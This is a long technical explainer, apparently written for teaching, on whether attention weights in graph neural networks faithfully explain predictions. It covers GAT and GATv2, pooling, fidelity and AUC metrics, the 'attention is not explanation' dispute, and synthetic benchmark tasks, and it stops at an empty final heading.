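# Attention weights in graph neural networks as explanations, and the effect of the layer at which attention is applied

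## Graph neural networks, attention, and what an explanation has to show

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that join them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. The nodes might be atoms joined by bonds in a molecule, or papers joined by citations in a citation network. Many GNNs use attention, which computes a weight for each node or edge and scales its contribution by that weight. People often read these weights as an explanation of the prediction. For example, if a GNN labels a molecule as mutagenic and puts most of its weight on one nitrogen atom and two oxygens, they might conclude that those atoms are the reason for the label.

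Whether the conclusion holds depends a good deal on which layer applies the weights. Each layer of a GNN mixes every node's features with those of its neighbours. If a weight multiplies an atom's raw input features, it applies to that atom alone. In a later layer, the weight is still assigned to one atom, but the features it multiplies already include information about the surrounding atoms.

### Message passing

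The features form a matrix X with one row per node, and the edges form a matrix A, where A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 if not. A GNN updates the rows of X layer by layer. In a survey of attention-based GNNs, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) split each layer into two steps. In the aggregate step, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and merges them into one message. In the combine step, it merges that message with its own current vector to produce its new vector. All nodes do this at once with the same learned parameters, so one trained network can run on graphs of different sizes.

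For example, a graph has three nodes in a line, a–b–c, with feature values 1, 2 and 5. Each layer adds a node's value to those of its neighbours. (A real layer would also multiply by a learned matrix and apply a nonlinear function.) After one layer, a holds 1 + 2 = 3, b holds 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, and c holds 2 + 5 = 7. After a second layer, a holds 3 + 8 = 11, b holds 18 and c holds 15. The 11 at node a is 2×1 + 2×2 + 5, so it includes the feature of c, which reached a through b although no edge joins a to c.

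The receptive field of a node at a given layer is the set of input nodes that can affect its vector there. For node a it is {a} at layer 0, {a, b} at layer 1 and {a, b, c} at layer 2. It grows by one hop (one step along an edge) per layer, so a three-layer network cannot carry information further than three hops. The receptive field does not determine how much each node in it affects the vector.

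To label individual nodes, the network passes their final vectors straight to a classifier. To label a whole graph, it needs a readout, a function that combines all the node vectors into one, usually by taking their sum, average or maximum. In the example above, a sum readout after two layers gives 44 and a maximum readout gives 18.

### Edge attention

In the plain sum every neighbour counts equally. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let the network learn how much each neighbour should count. Their graph attention network (GAT) computes each node's new vector in three steps. It gives every neighbour j of node i a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum:

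e_ij = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[W h_i ‖ W h_j])

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

h_i′ = σ(Σ_j α_ij W h_j)

Here h_i is the current vector of node i, W is a learned matrix, a is a learned vector, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, σ is another nonlinear function, and the sums run over i's neighbours and i itself. The middle line is the softmax function.

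Suppose the attention scores at node b in the earlier line a–b–c are 0 for a, 0 for b itself and 0.69 for c. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 2, so the attention weights are about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. With W set to 1 and σ left out, b's new value is about 0.25×1 + 0.25×2 + 0.5×5 = 3.25.

These weights are shares of a fixed total, so a weight of 0.1 is small if the node has two neighbours and very large if it has two hundred. Each layer computes its own weights, and Veličković and colleagues run several attention mechanisms, called heads, side by side in each layer. In a GAT with three layers of eight heads, each edge therefore has 24 weights in each direction.

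In the original formula, the order in which a head ranks neighbours also doesn't depend on the receiving node. *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) splits the vector a into two halves, so that the score becomes LeakyReLU(a₁ᵀW h_i + a₂ᵀW h_j). For a given receiving node i, the first term is constant, and neither LeakyReLU nor softmax changes the order of the scores, so the ranking of neighbours depends only on a₂ᵀW h_j. If a head ranks one node above another for one receiving node, it does so for every node that has both as neighbours. A high weight in a GAT head is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the neighbour suits this particular node, because the head ranks that neighbour high everywhere.

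Brody and colleagues fixed this by moving the vector a outside the nonlinearity, which gives e_ij = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W[h_i ‖ h_j]), and called the result GATv2. They tested both models on a toy problem in which each node had to find the one neighbour with the same letter. A single-head GAT could not fit even its training data, while GATv2 reached 100% test accuracy with up to 100 letters to choose from.

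### Node attention and pooling

Attention can also weight whole nodes. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, write node attention as

Z_i = α_i X_i

where X_i is the vector of node i at whatever layer the attention acts, α_i is a single number for that node, and the α_i sum to one over the graph. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on the features 1, 2 and 5, the nodes a, b and c come out as 0.1, 0.4 and 3.5.

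The purpose of pooling is to make the graph smaller. In the top-k pooling of *Graph U-Nets* (Gao and Ji, 2019), the network learns a vector p and scores each node by projecting its features onto p: y_i = X_i · p / ‖p‖. It keeps the k nodes with the highest scores, deletes the other nodes and their edges, and multiplies each remaining node's feature vector by sigmoid(y_i), a number between 0 and 1. The multiplication allows training to adjust p, because choosing the top k is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient.

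It is also what makes top-k pooling a form of attention. As Knyazev and colleagues point out, the output is the same product as before with some of the rows missing:

Z_i = α_i X_i if i is in P, and node i is absent otherwise

where P is the set of nodes the layer keeps. (The correspondence is slightly loose, because sigmoid gates do not sum to one. Knyazev and colleagues use softmax instead.) In top-k pooling, P holds a fixed share of each graph's nodes. If the share is 80%, every graph loses a fifth of its nodes, whether the useful ones number three or thirty. Knyazev and colleagues preferred a threshold: P holds every node whose weight exceeds some value α̃. With the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, top-k pooling with k = 2 keeps b and c, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps only c.

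A node that pooling gives a weight of zero can still affect its neighbours, because the next layer usually adds a constant (a bias) to every node's features. Deleting the node removes this effect and also removes its edges, which can leave other nodes isolated. Gao and Ji reduce this problem by joining all nodes within two hops of each other before they pool.

### The scoring layer and the application layer

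Every attention weight has a scoring layer and an application layer. The scoring layer is the one whose features the network uses to compute the weight, counting the raw input as layer 0. The application layer is the one whose features or edges the weight then multiplies or removes. Descriptions of a model tend to state only one of the two in the text, so readers have to work out the other from the equations.

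Top-k pooling projects a set of vectors onto the vector p and multiplies those same vectors by the resulting scores. If the vectors are the raw node features, the score of node a depends only on the features of a.

Lee, Lee and Kang (2019), in *Self-Attention Graph Pooling*, objected that such scores ignore the edges of the graph. Their method, SAGPool, computes the scores with a graph convolution, a message-passing step that averages over neighbours with fixed coefficients:

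Z = σ(D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) X Θ)

Ã is the matrix A with an edge added from each node to itself, D̃ holds the number of edges at each node, and Θ is the learned part. SAGPool then keeps the top-scoring nodes, as top-k pooling does, but it multiplies their scores by their features in X, which come from before the convolution, so the scoring layer is one step deeper than the application layer.

On the line a–b–c with raw features as X, the score of a now depends on the features of both a and b, but it still multiplies only a's own feature. Changing b's feature from 2 to 20 changes the weight on a, even though a's feature stays the same. In a variant that Lee and colleagues also describe, the scoring step stacks two convolutions, so c's feature affects the weight on a too. A large weight on a node can therefore result from the node's surroundings, even when the vector it multiplies contains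 only the node's own features. The difference between what a weight depends on and what it multiplies is much larger in designs that compute weights from deep features and apply them to the input graph itself.

### Faithfulness and explanation accuracy

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Explanation accuracy is how closely it matches the parts of the input that determine the correct answer, when those parts are known. Many authors call explanation accuracy plausibility, though *plausible* can also mean only that an explanation looks reasonable to a person, as it does in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

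The two can differ even in a simple case. Suppose the task is to count the green nodes in a graph, and every graph in the data has ten nodes, each either green or red. A network can get every answer right by counting the *red* nodes and subtracting that number from ten. For a graph with four green nodes and six red ones, it outputs 10 − 6 = 4.

Suppose this network has attention weights close to 1 on the green nodes and close to 0 on the red ones, but its final layer ignores the weighted features and takes the red count from an unweighted path. The weights have perfect explanation accuracy because they pick out exactly the nodes that define the task, but they are useless for explaining how the model works. Deleting a green node leaves the output at 4, while deleting a red one raises it to 5. A second network might do the same subtraction but put its weights on the red nodes and use those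 weights to compute its output. Its weights would be faithful to the model but entirely wrong by the standard of the task.

The same problem can arise outside artificial cases like the ten-node rule. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, warn that several different rationales can produce the same correct labels, and a trained GNN may have learned any one of them. If it learned a rationale other than the official one, comparing its explanation with the official one doesn't show whether the explanation matches what the GNN learned. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, deliberately produced the opposite failure. They trained self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph as the explanation, to display subgraphs very close to the human-defined answers while relying on attributes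 outside those subgraphs.

### Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the input

Researchers test faithfulness by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. This requires only access to the model, not a known answer. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the two standard scores. Fidelity+ is the change in the prediction after removing the parts that the explanation marks as important, and it should be large. Fidelity− is the change after keeping only those parts, and it should be small. For the network that counts red nodes, removing all six reds moves the output from 4 to 10, and keeping only the reds leaves it at 4, so an explanation that marks the reds passes both tests. One that marks the greens fails both, because removing the greens changes nothing and keeping only the greens gives 10.

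A finer version removes one node at a time. Knyazev and colleagues score node i by

|y_i − y| / Σ_j |y_j − y|

where y is the prediction for the full graph and y_i the prediction without node i. In the same example each red node gets 1/6 and each green node gets 0. This is a useful yardstick for attention, because it yields one number per node, just as node attention does.

Papers define these scores differently, even when they use the same name. *GInX-Eval* (2023) measures fidelity against the correct label, whereas the 2020 survey uses the model's original prediction, and the two differ whenever the model is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compare the model's whole probability distribution before and after masking. Removing part of a graph also creates a graph unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason and not because the missing part was important. GInX-Eval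 addresses this by retraining the model on the altered graphs, but the retrained model is not quite the one being explained.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that the choice of perturbation can change which method scores highest. They measured how well explanations from three GNNs held up when the rest of the graph changed. When the changes included replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of a different one, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When the test only deleted random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are within the spread between training runs, so the reversal is weak evidence, but the third model's score rose from 65 to 73 between the same two tests.

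Azzolin and colleagues' sharper objection is that Fidelity+ doesn't penalize an explanation for including edges outside the model's receptive field. If a one-layer GNN labels the node at the end of a long line, only that node and its single neighbour can affect the label. An explanation that names only the edge between them is perfect, while one that names every edge in the line consists almost entirely of irrelevant edges. Fidelity+ gives both the same score because it deletes the whole explanation, which cuts off the end node either way. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead, so that including irrelevant edges lowers the chance of deleting one that matters. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score on their metric fell from 54 to 34, while the score on a version of Fidelity+ that deletes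 edges at random rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

For edge attention, the word *remove* is also ambiguous, because most people would use it for two operations that give different results. In the GAT example, node b gave weights of 1/4 to a, 1/4 to itself and 1/2 to c, and its new value was 3.25. If the edge from c is deleted, the softmax redistributes c's share, so a and b get 1/2 each and the value falls by 1.75 to 1.5. If c's message is blocked but the weights stay as they were, the value falls by 2.5 to 0.75.

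In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) tested how much the choice between deleting an edge and blocking its messages matters in trained models. They ranked edges by each method, then scored both rankings with each method. In 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and model that they could report for GATv2 and graph convolutional networks, the gap between the rankings depended on the scoring method. In nine of the 11, each ranking scored better under the method that had produced it. In networks that take a plain sum over neighbours, where no coefficient depends on the other edges, the two methods agreed to within 0.00001. A fidelity score for attention weights therefore means little unless readers know whether edges were deleted or their messages were blocked.

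### Testing explanation accuracy against known answers

When the important nodes or edges are known, the usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen important item has a higher weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random weights score about 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. In the counting example, weights on the green nodes score 100% and weights on the red nodes score 0%.

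Suppose a graph has two important nodes with weights 0.40 and 0.15, and three unimportant ones with weights 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. The important node has the higher weight in five of the six possible pairs of an important and an unimportant node, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Knyazev and colleagues chose this measure for node attention because it depends on the order of the weights and not their size. They note that other measures can look too good when all the attention is on one node or spread evenly over the graph. The curve used to calculate the AUC also helps in picking a pooling threshold, since it shows how many unimportant nodes pooling keeps for each important node it drops.

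Because the AUC ignores how much the weights differ, it is 100% even if every important node has a weight of 0.21 and every unimportant node has 0.19. Nobody looking at those weights would see an explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) criticises the AUC for measuring only the probability that an important node ranks above an unimportant one, and adds recall and the area under the precision-recall curve.

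Agarwal and colleagues use a stricter measure, the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both the explanation and the known answer divided by the number in either. In the five-node example, an explanation made up of the two highest-weighted nodes contains one important node and one unimportant one, and misses the other important node. Its Jaccard index is 1/3, although the same weights had an AUC of 83%. When a graph has several valid answers, Agarwal and colleagues score the explanation against each and keep the highest score. Their example is MUTAG, a collection of molecules in which a carbon ring with the chemical group NH₂ or NO₂ counts as a valid reason for calling a molecule mutagenic.

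*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* notes that outside synthetic data there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare with. Explanations for most real graphs can therefore be checked only with removal tests and expert judgement. If an expert finds the highlighted atoms convincing, that does not show whether the model used them.

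## The argument that attention weights explain a prediction, and the objections to it

People who read attention weights as an explanation seldom say why the reading should work. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. An attention weight multiplies a node's vector, so it scales that node's contribution to the next step.
2. A larger weight therefore means a larger effect on the output.
3. The vector that the weight multiplies stands for that node's own input.
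4. So the weights rank the input nodes by their effect on the output.

Whether step 3 holds depends on the layer, because vectors in deeper layers already mix the features of several nodes. But the argument can fail at an earlier step, even in a single-layer network that applies attention weights to raw features.

### Why a larger weight need not mean a larger effect

Step 1 nearly restates the equations. In a GAT, neighbour j adds α_ij W h_j to the sum at node i, so doubling α_ij doubles what j adds.

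Step 2 leaves out the vector that the weight multiplies. Suppose one neighbour has a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 1, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 10. Their contributions have lengths 0.7 and 3, so the neighbour with the smaller weight adds over four times as much.

In trained models, a large attention weight can fall on a vector too short to contribute much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) compared the weights in the language model BERT with the lengths of the vectors they multiply, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts very large weights on the separator token, a marker between pieces of text. The token contributes little, however, because its vectors are short and tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and length were nearly unrelated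 (−0.06). In a GAT, the corresponding correction is to multiply each weight by the length of W h_j, which takes almost no extra computation.

The length of a neighbour's contribution (its attention weight times its value) isn't the same as its effect on the prediction either. Suppose two neighbours have weights of 0.4 each and values of 5 and −5, and a third has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1. The contributions are 2, −2 and 0.2. The first two neighbours receive four fifths of the attention, but their contributions cancel, so blocking both messages leaves the output at 0.2. Blocking only one of them would change the output by 2. When the values are vectors, a contribution can also be long but point in a direction that the classifier ignores.

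If someone deletes an edge and lets the softmax share out its weight again, the effect depends on something else entirely. Let z be the weighted average at a node and v_j the value that arrives from neighbour j. Then

z − z_without j = α_j (v_j − z) / (1 − α_j)

so what matters is how far the neighbour's value lies from the average. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on the values 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3. Deleting the neighbour with half of the attention leaves it at 3, while deleting either of the others moves it by 0.67.

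A weight can be large without the network having learned anything. If a node has one neighbour and no edge to itself, the softmax runs over a single score and gives exp(e)/exp(e) = 1, whatever the score is. In the line a–b–c without self-loops, both end nodes give b a weight of 1, even if b's features don't help the prediction. Training can't change that weight, because its gradient with respect to the score is zero. Sorting the edges of a sparse graph by weight therefore puts these edges at the top.

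### The dispute in language processing

How often these possibilities matter in practice is an empirical question, and the best-known attempt to answer it used text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models encoded the text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that passes over the words in both directions and produces one vector per word. The models then made their predictions from an attention-weighted sum of these vectors, which is node attention with words in place of nodes.

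Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with two such measures, the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in the output when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the seven classification datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

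They also reasoned that different weights should give different predictions. Holding the word vectors fixed, they shuffled the weights 100 times, and then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but the search found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. A typical shuffle of the weights for that review changed the output by 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as mathematically possible. Pat
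ients' records that the model labelled as showing diabetes were an exception. A few words seem to determine the prediction in those records, and moving attention away from them changed it.

The deletion formula suggests why shuffling can make so little difference. If all the vectors are nearly the same, v_j − z is close to zero for every word, and any set of weights gives nearly the same average. A BiLSTM makes the vectors more alike, since each one can carry information from the whole text. Jain and Wallace also suspected this mixing, and their comparison with models that processed each word separately before the attention step gives good support for it. In those models, the average τ on the same datasets rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

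Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement with other measures but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, and cut them off from the part of the network that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced them. The average film review in the data has 179 words, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights could give that number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

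Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own, one of which was to retrain each model with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Since learned attention weights made almost no difference in those models, they could not explain the predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. On the diabetes data the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

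Another test was to retrain the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without being deliberately altered. They varied widely for the non-diabetes texts, which makes the altered weights for those texts look less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to match the original predictions with different weights, and succeeded on all four remaining datasets. The predictions differed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average, while the weights differed by more than 0.4, out of a maximum of about 0.69. The differences in weights were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately, but still large.

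Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word on its own, and measured how well it could then learn the task:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
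| Model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset, and on three of the four they beat the alternative weights by a wide margin, so they do pick out useful words. But the evidence that these words are useful comes from a second network and doesn't show that the BiLSTM itself relied on them, so it is closer to evidence of explanation accuracy than of faithfulness.

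The alternative models don't prove that attention weights are unfaithful either, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, and each one's weights could correctly describe its own computation. The strongest evidence against step 2 is therefore that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, which neither side disputes.

Even that evidence is limited, because nobody has a perfect measure of importance to compare attention with. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such measure depends on assumptions, such as what to put in place of a missing input. They cite a comparison of six methods whose median rank correlation with one another was below 0.5. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, though, gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with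 attention, so disagreement between measures can't fully explain attention's weaker agreement with them.

Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that training with equal weights lowered accuracy by only about half a point on tasks with a single input text. Altering the weights reduced performance far more on tasks that compare two texts or generate new text. Both sides of the original dispute took many of their examples from single-text classification, where attention matters least.

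### What carries over to graphs

The same algebra applies to a GNN with node attention before its readout, because that GNN also predicts from a weighted sum. The test with equal weights is also easy to run, since a GAT with equal weights is a GNN that averages over neighbours. If it performs as well as a GAT with learned weights, the learned weights don't explain much.

Attention over edges can leave the weights less freedom to vary than attention over text. A film review has 179 weights that can trade off against each other, while a node with two neighbours and no self-loop has two weights that sum to one, so only one can vary independently. However, people often average a GAT's weights over heads and layers into one number per edge, which adds another assumption.

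The most useful result for graphs is probably the difference between the two kinds of text model. Attention agreed fairly well with gradients in the models that processed each word separately, but less well in the BiLSTM. A graph network that attends to raw node features resembles the first kind, while one that attends to features from deep layers is more like the BiLSTM. If the analogy holds, attention should explain predictions better when the network applies it early.

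Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) write in *Ex-GraphRAG* that the consensus is that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions. They study systems that retrieve part of a knowledge graph, encode it with a GNN and pass the result to a language model. They replace the GNN with an encoder that computes one term per node from that node's own features, scales it by distances in the graph and adds up the terms. Each node's share of the encoder's output is therefore known exactly, and all four steps of the argument hold for that output by design.

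With larger retrieved graphs, this system's top answer was correct for 29.3% of questions, compared with 28.2% for a GAT and 34.1% for the best GNN. But when Kor Sade and colleagues gave the language model text describing only the 25 nodes with the largest shares, accuracy fell to 21.2%. Many of the omitted nodes added little to the encoder's output but connected the important nodes to each other. Even in an exact ranking of contributions to one component, a node can therefore rank low and still be important to the whole system's answers.

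### The same ranking at every node

The original GAT has a problem that text models don't share: the fixed ranking of neighbours in each head, which Brody and colleagues call static attention. Formally, attention is static if every scoring function f that the layer can learn has some node j* with

f(h_i, h_j*) ≥ f(h_i, h_j) for every receiving node i and every node j.

Attention is dynamic if, for any assignment of a node φ(i) to each receiving node i, the layer can learn a scoring function f that gives φ(i) the highest score at every i.

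In a GAT, the receiving node can change how much its neighbours' attention weights differ, but not their ranking. Suppose three neighbours contribute 0, 1 and 2 to the score, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. A receiving node that adds 1 gets scores of 1, 2 and 3, and weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. One that adds −3 gets scores of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, and weights of 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. The third neighbour has the largest weight in both cases. Its weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40 only because LeakyReLU shrinks the differences between negative scores, so the lower weight is not evidence that this neighbour matters less to the second node.

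This objection differs from Jain and Wallace's, although Kor Sade and colleagues cite the two together. A static weight still scales a real contribution, so it can be perfectly faithful to what the layer computes, but it can't be read as showing that a neighbour suits one node in particular.

Extra heads help only partly. A single-head GAT failed on the toy matching problem, while one with eight heads fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. A static head also cannot exclude its top-ranked node where that node is irrelevant. This may be why GATv2, whose attention is dynamic, was much more robust when Brody and colleagues added false edges. GATv2 also outperformed GAT on all 12 of their benchmarks.

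GATv2 can learn a different ranking of neighbours for each node, but it doesn't always do so. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023) studied it for traffic scenes, where a graph may have only a few vehicles, in *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*. If the numbers that enter the LeakyReLU have the same sign for all of a node's neighbours, the function multiplies them all by the same constant. The receiving node then adds an equal amount to every neighbour's score, and the softmax cancels it. The parameters that handle the receiving node also get no gradient, so they can stay at their random starting values throughout training. The risk is greatest in small, sparse graphs because they have few pairs of neighbours with different signs. Researchers who use GATv2 therefore still need to check that its rankings differ between nodes.

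Magister and Liò (2026) deliberately used single-head static attention in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, though others regard static attention as a defect. They chose it because one global ranking is easier to interpret than a separate ranking for each node. A global ranking is useful for finding out which kinds of node a model favours overall, but it doesn't help explain why the model made a particular prediction.

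### Weights that change when the graph changes

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, also object that small changes to a graph can change the attention weights a great deal. On several graphs, they gave a few randomly chosen nodes extra edges and neighbours and measured the results. On Amazon-Photo, a graph of 7,650 products, the F1 score of a GAT fell from 0.82 to 0.24, that of GATv2 from 0.80 to 0.37, and that of a graph transformer only from 0.85 to 0.81.

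Their remedy, Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI), replaces the original weights w with new weights w̃ that have four properties:

- **Similar interpretation:** the k largest weights in w̃ mostly belong to the same neighbours as the k largest in w.
- **Stable interpretation:** they mostly stay the same when someone adds a small disturbance to w̃.
- **Close prediction:** the output with w̃ is close to the output with w.
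- **Stable prediction:** the output changes little when someone adds a small disturbance to w̃.

The conditions on the prediction are needed because weights with the same ranking can produce different outputs. Hu and colleagues give the example of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049). For neighbours with the values 1, 2 and 5, these weights produce averages of 2.1 and about 1.25. To find the weights w̃, FGAI repeatedly searches for the most damaging small disturbance and then adjusts the weights to withstand it. This takes up to 150% of the memory of the original model.

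With FGAI, the GAT on Amazon-Photo had an F1 score of 0.87 before the change to the graph and 0.86 after it, and its attention weights shifted about a fifth as much as they did without FGAI. Layer normalisation, a simpler defence, kept the weights almost as steady, but the model's F1 score was only 0.44 both before and after the change. FGAI wasn't always the best option, since GATv2 on the same graph scored 0.88 before and after when trained on deliberately disturbed examples, compared with 0.82 and 0.83 with FGAI.

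Most of these results concern stability rather than faithfulness. When a GAT's F1 score falls to 0.24, its predictions have changed, and a faithful explanation should change with them. FGAI also takes its ranking of neighbours from the original weights, so it will repeat any errors in that ranking. For the condition on stable predictions, Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as an output that doesn't change under disturbances of any size. The weights would then have no effect on the output, which is the objection Jain and Wallace raised to attention.

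Their edge-deletion test is better evidence. They ranked all the edges by attention, deleted up to half of them from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and measured the share of correctly labelled nodes that kept their label. On the original Amazon-Photo graph, each 10% of edges deleted from the top lowered that share for the GAT by about 13 percentage points, and each 10% from the bottom lowered it by about 4, so the weights did carry information about the edges' effect. After an attack that added nodes and edges, deleting the lowest-weighted edges made the GAT more accurate, so edges with small weights had been reducing its accuracy. With FGAI, the drops on the attacked graph were about 12 points from the top and 2 from the bottom, so its ranking still worked.

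### Penalising spread-out attention

Another approach is to train the model so that its weights are easier to trust. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried this with teams of simulated robots. Each robot is a node, every robot can send messages to every other, and a single GATv2 layer weights the messages. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

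L = L_task + λ H(α), where H(α) = −Σ α_i log α_i

H is the entropy of the attention weights, and it is high when attention is spread out. For four robots it is 1.39 if every weight is 0.25, and 0.17 if the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The penalty strength λ was 10 for one task and 50 for the other two.

Kailas and colleagues trained teams of three, four and five robots, with and without the penalty, on three tasks: steering to assigned goals without seeing the other robots, moving through a narrow passage, and finding a hidden landmark. They ran each team 50 times. They compared the raw attention weights with GNNExplainer, which gives each edge a value between 0 and 1, and GraphMask, which keeps or drops each edge. Both methods search for an explanation after training. They measured Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, and an unfaithfulness score that is zero when the explanation alone reproduces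 the model's output.

Without the penalty, GNNExplainer had the best fidelity and attention came second. The two had similar unfaithfulness scores, with attention slightly better in five of the nine combinations of task and team size. With the penalty, attention was the best of the three methods on both measures across all three tasks, while the results for GNNExplainer were mixed.

Kailas and colleagues explain this by comparing the weighted graph with its complement, in which each edge has weight 1 − α. Their distance is the sum of |2α_ij − 1| over all pairs of robots. For four robots, it is 8 when attention is uniform and 16 when each robot attends to only one robot. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because the distance stays at 8 until some weight exceeds one half. For example, if each robot's weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is lower than with uniform weights,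 but the distance is still 8.

The example with short and long vectors offers a simpler explanation. When the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the vector with the smaller weight contributes more if it is 2.4 times as long as the other. When they are 0.97 and 0.01, it has to be more than 97 times as long. Step 2 is therefore much less likely to fail when attention is concentrated. In addition, with only one attention layer, each weight still multiplies a vector from a single robot.

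The penalty changed the robots' behaviour somewhat, though Kailas and colleagues call the effect on performance negligible. Four-robot teams in the passage task earned less reward on average (32.1, down from 44.5), but more of their robots reached their goals (100%, up from 69%). Five-robot teams in the steering task improved from 80% to 90%. Results varied widely between runs, so each of these differences is weak evidence on its own.

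The penalty's benefit shrank when Kailas and colleagues applied the trained models to larger teams. With up to three more robots than in training, attention gave the best explanation in some cases and GNNExplainer did in others. They think the penalty has less effect at team sizes it wasn't applied to in training. Because the penalty changes the model during training, it can't make the weights of an existing GAT more faithful.

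## Experiments in which the correct attention weights are known

In the comparison of text models, attention seemed to explain predictions better when a network applied it early. To test this on graphs, researchers need tasks in which they know the important nodes in advance, so they can compare the learned weights with the correct ones. Knyazev and colleagues designed three such tasks. The claim about depth in graph networks comes from their paper, but they mainly studied whether attention helps a GNN handle test graphs that are larger or noisier than its training graphs.

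### Counting colours, counting triangles and reading digits

In the Colors task, every node is red, green or blue, and the network has to count the green ones. The edges don't matter. If a graph has four green nodes, the correct attention weight is 1/4 for each of them and 0 for every other node. The training set has only 500 graphs, with 4 to 25 nodes each. The network is tested on ordinary graphs, larger graphs with up to 200 nodes, and large graphs with new colours. The new colours mix red, blue and a fourth channel that was zero in all the training graphs, but never contain green.

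In Triangles, the network counts the triangles in a graph. Each node's only feature is its number of edges. The correct weight for node i is T_i / Σ_j T_j, where T_i is the number of triangles that include node i. If two triangles share one node, that node has T = 2 and the other four have T = 1, so the correct weights are 1/3 for the shared node and 1/6 for each of the others. The network trains on 30,000 graphs of up to 25 nodes, and the larger test graphs have up to 100.

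The third task, MNIST-75sp, uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. Knyazev and colleagues split each image into at most 75 patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. Each patch is a node whose features are its brightness and position, and the edges depend on how close the patches are. The correct weights are equal for all patches that aren't black, and zero for the black background. One noisy test set adds random noise to the brightness. Another adds two colour channels and has stronger noise in all three channels.

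Attention didn't act at the same place in the three tasks:

| Task | What the weights multiply | How the network computes the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | Raw input features | Projection onto a learned vector p |
| Triangles | Hidden features, at two pooling layers | A separate three-layer GNN |
| MNIST-75sp | Hidden features | Projection onto a learned vector p |

### Accuracy with and without correct attention

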